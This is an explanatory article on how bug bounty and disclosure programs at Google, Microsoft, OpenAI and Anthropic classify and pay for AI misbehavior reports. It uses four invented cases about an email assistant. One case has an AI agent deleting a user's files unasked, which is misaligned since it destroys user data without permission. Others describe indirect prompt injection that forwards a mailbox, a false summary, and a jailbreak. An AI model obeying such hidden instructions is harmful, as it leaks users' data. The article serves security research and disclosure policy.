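# How bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure programs classify AI model misbehavior

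## What happens to a report about an AI system's misbehavior?

Software companies rely partly on outsiders to report security vulnerabilities in their products. A company that wants these reports publishes a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), with a channel for submitting them and rules about what the company will accept. If it also pays for reports that meet its rules, it runs a bug bounty. The CVE Program, which is separate from both, is a voluntary international effort that catalogs publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one a CVE identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability.

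Bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure programs were developed for conventional software, where a programmer can fix a flaw by correcting the code. An AI system built on a language model can have coding errors too, but it can also misbehave when its code has none. A user may prompt it to do something its developer has forbidden. It may follow instructions in a stranger's email as if its owner had given them. It may also do damage that nobody asked for.

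Researchers disagree about whether such behavior needs its own rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which examines the policies of 264 AI vendors, describes two positions. One view is that AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data. The other is that the result matters more than the mechanism, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability regardless of how it works. A program that takes the second view applies an impact criterion, which judges a report by the effect on a victim rather than by the technique.

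The broadest term for this misbehavior is *flaw*, meaning any behavior of an AI system that violates its stated purpose or policy, whether or not it is a security vulnerability. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the word in much the same sense in *FLARE-AI*. They talked to people who look for flaws in AI systems and found that many did not know which reporting channels existed or which applied to the flaw they had found.

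### Four reports about one email assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads and summarizes a user's mail, sends replies and organizes attached files. This assistant is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending mail, browsing or running code. Four people send the company reports about it. The reports are invented and are labeled A to D.

| Report | Who supplied the text | What the assistant did | Who was harmed |
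|---|---|---|---|
| A | A stranger, in hidden text in an email the user received | Forwarded the mailbox to the stranger | The user |
| B | A stranger, in hidden text in an email the user received | Gave a false summary of the email | The user, if the user believed it |
| C | The user | Gave instructions that its safeguards should have refused | Nobody yet; perhaps a third party later |
| D | The user, with an ordinary request | Deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete | The user |

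Reports A and B describe indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. Report A also involves exfiltration, which means sending data to someone who is not entitled to it.

Report C describes a jailbreak, an input that lets a user get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. A jailbreak that works on most questions in a prohibited domain is called a universal jailbreak. Many programs would also call C a content issue, meaning a report about what a model says rather than about access gained or actions taken through it. Report B is harder to classify because a stranger manipulated the assistant, as in A, but the assistant only produced words.

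Experts disagree about how jailbreaking and prompt injection are related. The security foundation OWASP treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. The US standards agency NIST has also classified it this way, which the software developer Simon Willison called a misclassification in his January 2024 note *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Blue41's *Prompt Injection 101* separates the two more neatly, treating jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others, such as leaking data. The disagreement has practical consequences, because Piao and colleagues found vendors far more willing to accept reports of prompt injection than of jailbreaks. A researcher who follows OWASP and files report C as "prompt injection" may find that the vendor treats it as a jailbreak and rejects it.

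### From submission to publication

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the usual course of a report into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the remedy. A coordinator such as CERT/CC sometimes mediates between the researcher and the vendor. More often, the researcher writes directly to the vendor or to a platform the vendor has hired, and the vendor then makes most of the decisions.

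Suppose the email company in report A uses HackerOne, a firm that runs such programs for others. The researcher has to provide numbered steps, a working demonstration, and an account of what an attacker could do with the flaw and what damage would follow. The report then goes through triage, a first assessment of whether it is reproducible, new and in scope, and of how severe the flaw is. For customers who buy the service described in HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI system usually examines the report within 5 to 15 minutes. It may pass the report to human analysts, ask the researcher for more information or, if its confidence is high enough, close the report on its own. An AI system may well be the first to judge a report of another AI system's misbehavior, but it cannot overrule an analyst on validity, severity or payment.

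HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* lists typical timings of two to four business days for triage, then four to ten days for the vendor's own team to confirm the impact. The vendor's team makes the final decision. According to *HackerOne Process*, the internal procedure published by the software company GitLab, the company's security engineers usually trust the platform's validation but may repeat it. They decide whether a report is out of scope, a duplicate, or a description of a feature working as intended. The vendor both writes and interprets the scope, which is the set of products and kinds of flaw for which a program accepts or rewards reports.

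A report that fails at this point gets a label, which can affect the researcher's reputation score on the platform. HackerOne's *Report States* defines "Informative" reports as those with valid information that requires no action. These include both out-of-scope submissions and risks that the vendor knows about and accepts, and the researcher cannot tell from the label alone which was meant. A "Not Applicable" report contains no valid, reproducible issue, and the researcher loses five reputation points. Researchers gain seven points for a resolved report and lose ten for spam. If the team cannot reproduce the behavior, it marks the report "Needs More Info", and after 30 days in that state the report closes as Informative. These rules give researchers reasons not to report odd behavior that appears only occasionally.

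A report can be closed as a duplicate if the vendor already knew about the problem. HackerOne also allows the label when a single fix resolves several submissions with one underlying cause. If the email company stopped its assistant from reading hidden text, it could fairly close report B as a duplicate of A, even though one concerns a stolen mailbox and the other a bad summary. At GitLab, a later report that demonstrates a greater impact still earns the difference between the two awards.

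The platform's analyst proposes a severity score, and the vendor's engineer makes the final decision. They use CVSS, a standard formula that produces a score from 0 to 10 based on how hard the attack is and how much confidentiality, integrity or availability the target loses. The payment depends on this score. At GitLab, one colleague must approve an award for a flaw of low or medium severity, and two must approve an award for anything higher. GitLab pays part of the larger awards at triage and the rest when a fix ships, or after 30 days if that comes first.

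Product engineers make the fix, and the researcher may test it before anything is published. GitLab makes its own record of the flaw public 90 days after releasing a patch. On HackerOne, researchers may ask to publish a closed report, but they need the program's approval first, even for reports closed as Informative or Not Applicable. Under one available setting, resolved reports become public after 30 days if the program neither agrees nor refuses. This default does not apply to rejected reports. GitLab cancels requests to publish reports it closed without a fix, but allows publication if the researcher insists. A researcher who thinks a vendor has judged wrongly can ask HackerOne to mediate. HackerOne's rules forbid researchers from threatening to publish. The public record of these programs therefore overrepresents cases in which the vendor agreed that something was wrong.

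### Three systems, three answers

A VDP commits an organization to evaluating reports and to little else. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* lists its parts as a statement of purpose, a scope, a safe harbor, instructions for reporting, and an account of how the organization will evaluate reports. The safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and for many of them it matters more than money. A bounty program adds payment, usually with a narrower scope and a table of reward amounts. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) lets federal agencies add bounties as an option on its platform for disclosure policies. An organization can therefore accept a report under its VDP, thank the researcher, and fix the flaw without owing any payment.

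A CVE identifier is used to alert everyone who uses a product to a particular vulnerability, not to decide whether anyone deserves a reward. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, each within an agreed scope. Many are vendors that assign them to vulnerabilities in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, has the first opportunity to assign an identifier. Anyone who disagrees with its decision may dispute it. The published record must give the type or cause of the vulnerability, for which the rules recommend CWE, a public catalog of types of weakness.

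A report can therefore earn a bounty without receiving a CVE identifier. GitLab pays the full bounty for vulnerabilities in features that are off by default, but it doesn't issue identifiers for them. Nor does it issue them for experimental or beta features, on the grounds that these lack formal versions and support commitments. It also pays for reports of leaked passwords and access tokens, but it doesn't calculate a CVSS score or request an identifier for them because there is nothing to patch. If the email assistant were a beta product under such a policy, report A could earn a substantial bounty and still not appear in the CVE catalog.

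A vulnerability can also receive a CVE identifier even if the person who reported it gets no bounty. The second person to find a vulnerability normally isn't paid, and a researcher who breaks the program's rules of engagement forfeits the bounty, but the vulnerability still exists in both cases. The CVE Program tells CNAs to assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available.

### What the ordinary rules take for granted

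These procedures treat a bug as a defect that anyone can trigger again, that harms an identifiable person, and that a discrete change can remove. Repeatability matters because, as GitLab explains, engineers who cannot repeat a fault will struggle to find its cause, propose a sensible fix or check that the fix works. Without a victim, there is no loss to score and so no obvious price. Much of the process also depends on the fix, including the final payment, the test for duplicates and the date of publication. Even the CVE Program, which does not wait for a fix, counts vulnerabilities by whether each could be fixed independently.

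Language models don't fit this pattern well. Their output is often partly random, so the same input may cause trouble on one attempt and not on the next. Their behavior is learned from data rather than written by a programmer, which makes their vulnerabilities harder to identify precisely, according to the Georgetown research center CSET. Even before AI products arrived, not every program was built around discrete fixes. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in the version current in March 2025, before the company set up a separate AI program, distinguished security loopholes, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with a useful feature and call for protections around it.

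Report A is the closest of the four to an ordinary bug. It has an attacker and a victim, and anyone can confirm the loss by checking the stranger's inbox. The difficulty is in fixing it. The company can make the assistant ask before it forwards mail, and an engineer can test that discrete change, but it is harder to stop the model from following instructions it reads in an email. The NIST report that Willison discussed found no "comprehensive or foolproof solution" to adversarial prompting. If another researcher then extracts the mailbox by a different route, the company has to decide whether to treat this as a new flaw or as an incomplete fix of the old one.

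Report B is hard to confirm as a repeatable defect. Models produce false summaries even without an attacker, so one false summary is weak evidence that the hidden text caused it. The triage team would have to run the email many times, with and without the hidden text, and compare the error rates, which is closer to running an experiment than to following numbered steps. The harm is also uncertain because it depends on whether the user believed the summary and acted on it.

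Report C has no immediate victim. The user asked for the forbidden instructions and received them, nobody's account was affected, and any harm would come later, to a third person. The fix is also disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. OWASP holds that effective prevention requires continuing updates to a model's training and safety mechanisms. They can both be right if fixing one jailbreak leaves the model open to the next, but then a company that offers a bounty for each jailbreak could keep paying indefinitely.

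Report D has the clearest victim of all, someone whose files are gone, but no attacker. The form that Longpre and colleagues designed for AI flaws includes early questions about whether harm has already occurred and whether a person with bad intent could use the flaw. For D, the answer to the first is clearly yes and the answer to the second is perhaps no. An ordinary security bug caught in time would get the opposite answers. The user also supplied nothing unusual that an engineer could replay, and running the same request again may not delete any files. GitLab prefers not to involve its product teams until its security engineers have reproduced a problem. Under a rule like that, report D might never reach the people who could change the assistant.

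## How do Google and Microsoft decide which model behavior is a security bug?

Google and Microsoft both apply the impact criterion. They treat a manipulated model as a security bug only when an attacker uses it to take something from someone else or to act in that person's place. The companies differ in how much they pay for each kind of harm, where they send the reports they exclude, and how they classify an attack that changes only the model's text.

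### Google's 2023 criteria

In October 2023, Google extended its bounty program to generative AI and published a table of attack scenarios marked in or out of scope (Google, 2023). It accepted two main kinds of prompt injection: those that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account or assets, and those that target a tool whose responses are used to make decisions directly affecting the victim. Google excluded jailbreaks, hallucinations and other false or forbidden output that users produced in their own sessions.

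Google judged other attacks on models in the same way. It accepted reports of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave as an attacker chooses, only if the product used the model's output to change a victim's account or data. An input that reliably fooled a classifier counted if the classifier was a security control and the mistake could plausibly cause harm. Researchers who extracted training data had to show that it was sensitive and not public. Extracting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Google also accepted reports from anyone who extracted a confidential model's exact weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, although the victim in that case was Google and not a user.

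One of Google's exclusions covered harmful uses that other tools already allowed, such as getting a model to answer a dangerous question when the answer was already online. Two reports of the same model breaking the same policy could therefore be treated differently, depending on whether an attacker could have done the same harm without the model.

Google placed these criteria in its abuse program, which it had built for harmful uses of working features. It based rewards there on an attack's impact and probability. Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, along with the number of people at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and on how likely the victim was to notice. A report that scored high on both could earn up to $13,337, while one that scored low on both earned only public credit.

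Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* lists more than 140 reports and over $50,000 in rewards from the first year. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other programs, which is some evidence that the criteria selected reports engineers could act on. When staff could not reproduce a behavior, even with the same model and settings, they could not tell whether the report was wrong, they had made a mistake, or the behavior happened about once in a hundred attempts. An impact criterion doesn't remove this difficulty, because the triage team still has to reproduce the harm.

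### The dedicated program of October 2025

Google's managers later conceded that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. To address this, Google created a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced it on October 6, 2025. The new program took over AI issues from the abuse program and put abuse and security rewards under a single set of rules.

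By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI issues. Much of this may have come from an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo that April. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists over $400,000 in rewards from the event, for more than 70 reports. The two totals may not count exactly the same payments, but the jump from $50,000 in the first year suggests that invited specialists found far more than the open program had.

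A report belongs in Google's new program if interaction with a language model or other generative system is integral to the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An ordinary coding error in an AI product would not qualify, however serious. Google divides the qualifying flaws into eight categories. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the rewards for the two highest-paying categories, and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* gives the $5,000 limits.

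| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code that other users see on a Google-branded site, without a warning that a user supplied it | $5,000 |
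| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Lastingly manipulates a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control failures | Obtains other data that access controls should protect | Lower |
| Unauthorized use | Turns on server features without authorization | Lower |
| Denial of service | Lastingly blocks a service | Lower |

The flagship products are Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, which include Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier includes AI Studio, Jules and the less central Workspace applications. A third tier covers most of Google's other AI features. Bonuses for a well-written or novel report can raise the top reward to $30,000. One panel reviews every report and pays the highest amount available under either the abuse or the security rewards, so a researcher shouldn't lose money by filing under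 the wrong heading.

Google pays the most for attacks that act on a victim's account, somewhat less for attacks that steal from it, and much less for attacks that leave the AI in a manipulated state but haven't yet done either. The reward also depends on the product. The same rogue action earns $5,000 more in Gmail than in AI Studio, presumably because it would harm more people.

### How Google excludes prompt injection and still pays for it

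SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine report that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers intended). But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two of Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, and both are prompt injections. In one, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injection makes the AI summarize all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker's account.

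The two accounts are compatible because Google pays for what an attack achieves, and prompt injection is a technique. Google's stated reason for the exclusion is that a bounty program is the wrong format for "content-related issues". Under these rules, an injection that changes only the words on a user's screen is a content issue, while one that unlocks a door is a rogue action. The clearest statement of this is in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, which Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo presented at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. It describes the program's scope as including sensitive data exfiltration and rogue actions "caused by indirect prompt injection".

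Google therefore excludes reports that show only that Gemini obeyed a stranger's hidden text. To earn a reward, a researcher has to show that the injection led to a harmful result, such as an opened door or stolen email.

This arrangement suits indirect prompt injection, which Google does not expect to eliminate. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that a company cannot solve the problem and then move on. If that is right, paying for every successful injection would be as open-ended as paying for every jailbreak, but Google can close a particular route from an injection to a door lock.

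Google asks people to report content issues through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that these capture details such as the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model. This is a reasonable response to Google's difficulty reproducing reported behavior during the first year, but it also means that the person who found the behavior has no chance of a reward.

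Google changed two related programs in 2026. On October 1, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software after a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). In its general program, it will automatically publish reports submitted from December 1, 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix (Google, *Expanding Transparency*). Neither announcement mentions the AI program. If Google extended automatic publication to it, the public would see the highest-paid reports of rogue actions and data theft, but not a context manipulation report that earned $5,000 or anything Google had rejected as a content issue.

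### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft publishes a severity classification for AI systems to guide triage by its security response center. One part covers what Microsoft calls inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection and other attacks that manipulate a model's response to a particular request without altering the model. Microsoft rates an injection Critical if it lets the attacker exfiltrate another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click at least once, the rating falls to Important.

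The same two ratings apply to input perturbation, in which an attacker subtly alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model gets it wrong. The techniques have little in common, but Microsoft gives them the same rating when they lead to the same loss. Microsoft also considers how easily an attack succeeds when it sets severity, so a required click matters even though a stolen mailbox is just as bad for its owner either way. Google's old abuse grid likewise combined the size of the harm with its likelihood.

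Microsoft also lists a lesser result, in which an attacker can only "influence or manipulate the generated output". The text of the table gives no severity for this. Microsoft's post introducing the classification, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, bases severity on how the product uses the manipulated response. If only the attacker sees it, Microsoft considers it out of scope. The severity is higher if the product shows it directly to other users or uses it to make decisions that affect them. On this reasoning, no single rating could cover every case of influence over output.

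Microsoft has tightened its definitions since that post. It originally counted an injected command as a vulnerability if the command made the model perform a completely different task, subject to the rule about who was affected. Its current definition of prompt injection requires a specific security impact. The original post also treated system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability whose severity depended on how sensitive the prompt was. Microsoft now says that extraction by any method is not a vulnerability.

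Google's 2023 criteria were less strict and covered the extraction of a system prompt that contained sensitive information. The stricter rule makes sense if developers assume that users will eventually see these prompts and keep secrets out of them. It works less well if a developer has put a secret in the prompt anyway, because extracting the prompt then causes a loss.

The rest of Microsoft's classification covers information that an attacker can infer by using a model, and the rating depends on how sensitive that information is. Reconstructing individual records from the training data is rated Important if they are confidential, Moderate if they are for general business use, and Low if they are public. Getting a model to reveal another user's confidential input is Important. Copying a confidential model is Critical, the same rating Microsoft gives to stealing a user's data without the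 user clicking anything. Google also treats model theft as a qualifying bug but ranks it below the theft of users' data, paying at most $5,000 for it, a third of its top reward for exfiltrating users' data.

### What Microsoft pays for

Microsoft's awards depend on the type of flaw as well as its severity. Under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of its Copilot assistant, a high-quality report of inference manipulation earns $8,000 if the flaw is Critical, $4,000 if it is Important and $1,000 if it is Moderate. A high-quality report of a Critical code injection, a conventional software flaw, earns $30,000. When a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the largest. The top award for information disclosure is $12,000, so a researcher whose prompt injection leaks private data has good reason to argue that it belongs in that category too.

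Reports that typically earn nothing from Microsoft include prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, attempts to leak the system prompt, and cases in which the model appears to run a user's code but doesn't. Microsoft also asks researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, so a researcher who manipulates Copilot may have to work out whether the fault is in the model or in the product around it. This can be difficult from outside.

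Two of Microsoft's more general exclusions could matter just as much. Microsoft may decline reports that depend on extensive or unlikely user actions, and reports of vulnerability patterns for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. If it were working on a general defense against prompt injection, it could use the second exclusion to refuse payment for another example, even one with a clear victim. Microsoft says it reviews submissions case by case, so the exclusion allows it to refuse such a report but doesn't require it to.

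The workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, works inside Outlook and other office applications, so it is the closer match for the email assistant in reports A to D. Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty for it only from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and only for participants in a live hacking event. That program paid only for flaws rated Critical or Important. Microsoft may still pay for flaws in the workplace assistant now that the event is over, because its Standard Award Policy can cover reports outside an individual program's scope.

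Microsoft handles content issues separately, in categories that range from chemical and biological weapons to election falsehoods, hate speech, unfair treatment and profanity. It gives these issues no severity rating and classifies each only as in or out of scope for investigation, based on how detailed the response was, whether the information was available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the system. The Copilot bounty explicitly excludes content issues, and they would not qualify anyway because it pays only for flaws rated Moderate or higher.

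People can still report content issues in Copilot through Microsoft's security reporting portal by choosing "AI derived harm" as the impact, whereas Google sends such reports to product feedback. Researchers reporting to Microsoft therefore don't have to decide whether an issue is a security bug to know where to send it. The exception is child sexual abuse material, which Microsoft's security response center cannot accept and people must report elsewhere.

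### Reports A to D under both sets of rules

Suppose that each company sold the email assistant as one of its main products and received the four reports.

| Report | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| A: a stranger's hidden text makes the assistant forward the mailbox | Sensitive data exfiltration, up to $15,000 before bonuses | Critical without a click, Important with one |
| B: a stranger's hidden text makes the assistant give a false summary | Probably a content issue, with no reward | Influence on output, with an uncertain rating |
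| C: the user obtains forbidden instructions | Content issue, with no reward | Content issue, perhaps in scope for investigation, with no bounty |
| D: the assistant deletes files unasked | Probably an alignment issue, with no reward | No clear category |

Report A is almost identical to Google's example of a stolen mail summary. Microsoft's rating depends on when the assistant reads the email. If it processes each email as it arrives, the victim does nothing and the flaw is Critical. If the user first has to ask for a summary, Microsoft could count the request as interaction and rate the flaw Important. Under the consumer Copilot bounty, the lower rating would cut the award for a well-written report of the same attack from $8,000 to $4,000.

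Report B shows where the two companies' rules are least settled. Under Google's 2023 criteria, a researcher might have argued that the summary influenced a decision that affected the victim. None of the 2025 categories clearly covers a single false summary, because it doesn't change the account, leak anything, or cause lasting manipulation. If the hidden text had corrupted something the assistant stored and used in every later summary, the researcher could have reported it as context manipulation, for up to $5,000.

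The one argument for B at Microsoft is that the manipulated answer appears to someone other than the attacker. Microsoft rated that as more severe in the post that introduced the classification. But the bounty requires a *security* impact on another user, and Microsoft could reasonably say that a misleading sentence has none. B doesn't fit the content categories well either. The closest is false information intended to deceive the public, but the attacker in B deceived only one person, who was reading their own mail.

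Report C does not qualify under either company's rules because the attacker and the user are the same person. Microsoft might still investigate if the instructions concerned something such as a chemical weapon and were not readily available elsewhere. Google would ask the researcher to use the feedback button.

Report D involves a greater loss than B, but Google and Microsoft both define their security categories by what an attacker can do, so loss alone doesn't meet their impact criterion. Google's highest category covers attacks that modify a victim's data, and no one attacked the victim in D. If a stranger's email had triggered the same deletion, Google might have paid up to $20,000. Microsoft's content table doesn't cover D either, because nothing was wrong with what the assistant wrote. Microsoft reserves the right to classify issues it hasn't listed, so a researcher could still submit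 the report, with no assurance that it would qualify.

### The same text with different permissions

Under this criterion, the same model and hidden text can be classified differently if the product gives the model different permissions. An assistant that can only read mail can produce report B. Once the company lets it send mail, the same weakness can produce report A. If the assistant must ask before sending, the attack needs a click, and Microsoft's rating drops from Critical to Important. If the confirmation message is so clear that few people would approve the send request, Microsoft could reject the report for requiring unlikely user actions. Google would move the attack into its most valuable category if the assistant were connected to a door lock.

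Throughout these changes, the model has the same weakness of following instructions in text from a stranger. Google and Microsoft rate what the product lets the stranger do by exploiting that weakness. This has a clear advantage because product engineers can often change those permissions without waiting for a better model.

It also discourages early warnings. Someone who shows that a read-only assistant obeys hidden text has found the weakness behind report A before anyone's mail could be stolen, but is unlikely to be rewarded. If the company later lets the assistant send mail, another researcher can demonstrate the theft and claim the money. Google does not reward issues it already knows about, so it would have to decide whether the earlier feedback made the theft a known issue or the added impact made it a new one. A researcher who cares mainly about payment may do better to keep quiet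 until the product gains more permissions.

It can also matter who granted the permission. In the event program for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft excluded vulnerabilities in agents that users had created with an insecure design. A flaw that lets Microsoft's own assistant forward a mailbox to a stranger may be Critical, but the same theft could fall outside the bounty if an employee had built a similar assistant with Microsoft's tools and let it send mail without asking.

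## How do OpenAI and Anthropic separate safety reports from security reports?

Google and Microsoft usually pay nothing for a report of a manipulated model unless they accept it as a security bug. OpenAI pays for some of these reports through a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026 and covers certain kinds of misuse and harmful behavior that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Anthropic pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code through its public security bounty, and asks people to email reports about its models' output.

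### What OpenAI's security bounty excluded

OpenAI originally considered model safety issues a poor fit for a bounty. An older version of its security bounty policy, from when the top reward was $20,000, said they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research. The policy therefore excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses, including jailbreaks, requests for malicious code, and hallucinations in which the model only pretends to run a program or reveal a secret. Researchers had to report these through a feedback form, but OpenAI's safe harbor covered people who studied them within the rules.

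The one exception was that OpenAI would reward a content issue if it also had a directly verifiable security impact on a service in scope. A researcher could have argued that a hijacked agent met this test, but the outcome would have depended on how OpenAI interpreted "security impact". The argument would have been weaker if the agent had done something harmful without exposing data or breaking an access control.

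### The three areas of the Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI (2026) announced the new program on March 25. The first of its three areas is agents, including those that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other applications. OpenAI accepts reports that an attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive information or perform a harmful action. It also accepts reports that one of its agents can perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale. Reports of other potentially harmful actions by its agents qualify if they show "plausible and material harm".

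The second area is OpenAI's proprietary information, including model outputs that reveal proprietary details about the model's reasoning. The third is account and platform integrity, which covers ways to bypass controls on automated use, manipulate the signals that make an account look trustworthy, or evade a ban. In both areas, the immediate victim is often OpenAI rather than a user, so "safety" in the program's name covers more than protecting people from a model.

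Jailbreaks remain outside the program, but both companies handle some of them separately. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in a private biology program, and Anthropic also seeks universal jailbreaks in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities, but it keeps much of the older view that a bounty should pay for discrete bugs. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that a flaw must lie in the design or implementation of an active product, that an attacker must be able to abuse it to cause material harm, and that it must be fixable through a clear set of steps. OpenAI won't pay for general suggestions for improving a product. It may make exceptions for flaws outside the program's three areas, but these too need a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy.

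### What the 50% threshold means

OpenAI accepts reports of third-party prompt injection only if the behavior is reproducible at least half the time. If the hidden email in report A makes the assistant forward a mailbox on only 20% of attempts, the report would probably fail. But an attacker who sends that email to 1,000 users can expect to steal about 200 mailboxes. OpenAI would accept a report of an attack that works half the time, even if it can reach only 100 users and would steal about 50 mailboxes.

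An attacker can also try the same user again. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 49% after three emails and 59% after four. A researcher could therefore argue that four emails count as a single attack that meets the threshold. OpenAI's announcement does not define an attempt, so the triage team would have to decide whether to accept this argument.

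The attempts may not be independent. For example, the email might always work on the fifth of users who have a particular setting turned on and never on anyone else. Resending it to the others would achieve nothing, but the attacker would still take about 200 mailboxes out of 1,000. The researcher could turn the setting on in a test account, reproduce the theft every time, and meet the threshold. An attack that took as many mailboxes but failed at random could miss the threshold.

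OpenAI's announcement did not explain why it chose 50%. One plausible reason is that engineers need to know whether a fix has worked. If an attack normally succeeds half the time, the chance of seven failures in a row without a fix is less than 1%, so seven failures after a fix would be strong evidence that it worked. For an attack that succeeds 20% of the time, engineers would need 21 failures in a row to be equally confident. Automated tests could easily run the extra attempts, so the difficulty of checking a fix is a weak reason to reject an attack that threatens many people. The threshold may be more useful for limiting the number of reports based on a lucky result.

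Even then, a small number of trials can mislead. An attack with a true success rate of 50% will succeed fewer than five times in ten about 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% will succeed at least five times about 3% of the time. Researchers whose attacks have success rates close to the threshold need to run many more trials, and the triage team can compare results only if it uses the same product version and settings.

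OpenAI could instead treat reliability as one part of severity, as Microsoft does when it considers how easily an attack succeeds. An attack that worked 20% of the time could then still earn a bounty, though a smaller one than an attack that worked 50% of the time. Researchers testing OpenAI's products have trouble making the case from the number of potential victims. ITPro notes that they may use only their own test accounts as victims, so they can calculate what would happen across 1,000 users but can't demonstrate it.

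The threshold could also exclude attacks that OpenAI has only partly fixed. If OpenAI cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 20%, users would be safer, but the remaining attack would no longer be eligible under the injection rule. A researcher who found that many users were still exposed would have to rely on OpenAI's discretion or find a more reliable version of the attack.

### Rerouting and the difference in rewards

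OpenAI's safety and security teams triage submissions and may move them between their programs according to scope and "ownership" (roughly, which team is responsible for the problem), so researchers don't have to choose the correct program at first. OpenAI's one explicit instruction is to use the security bounty to report access to features, data or functions beyond a user's permissions.

The distinction is easy to miss. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* says the safety program rewards reports of flaws that give users unauthorized access to features and data. OpenAI's announcement assigns those flaws to the security program, so a researcher who relied on Quinn's account would submit to the wrong one. Rerouting should keep the report from being rejected, but it could change how much the researcher can earn.

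OpenAI's maximum safety reward at launch was $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a researcher had to describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to address it. OpenAI kept discretion over the amount. The maximum in its security program was already $100,000.

Typical rewards differed less than these maximums. Quinn found that OpenAI paid an average of $500 for two safety reports in the program's first few days. The average security reward over the preceding three months was $590.95. Two reports are too few to say much about the safety program, but the security average shows that very large awards were rare. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* describes one award from before the later increase, $5,000 to the firm Parameter Labs for a flaw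 that let it read private chats.

OpenAI then raised its security rewards in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical flaws in core products can now earn a base reward of $30,000, while exceptional ones can still earn $100,000 before bonuses. The midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* describes an example from OpenAI in which the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577 with bonuses.

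The increase applied to the security program. If the safety maximum is still $7,500, the choice of program now makes a much larger difference to the payout. Punto Informatico gives access to users' messages as an example of an exceptional security flaw, worth up to $100,000 before bonuses. An attacker who reads private messages by hijacking someone's agent may cause similar harm, but a researcher who reports it under the safety program could receive less than a tenth as much.

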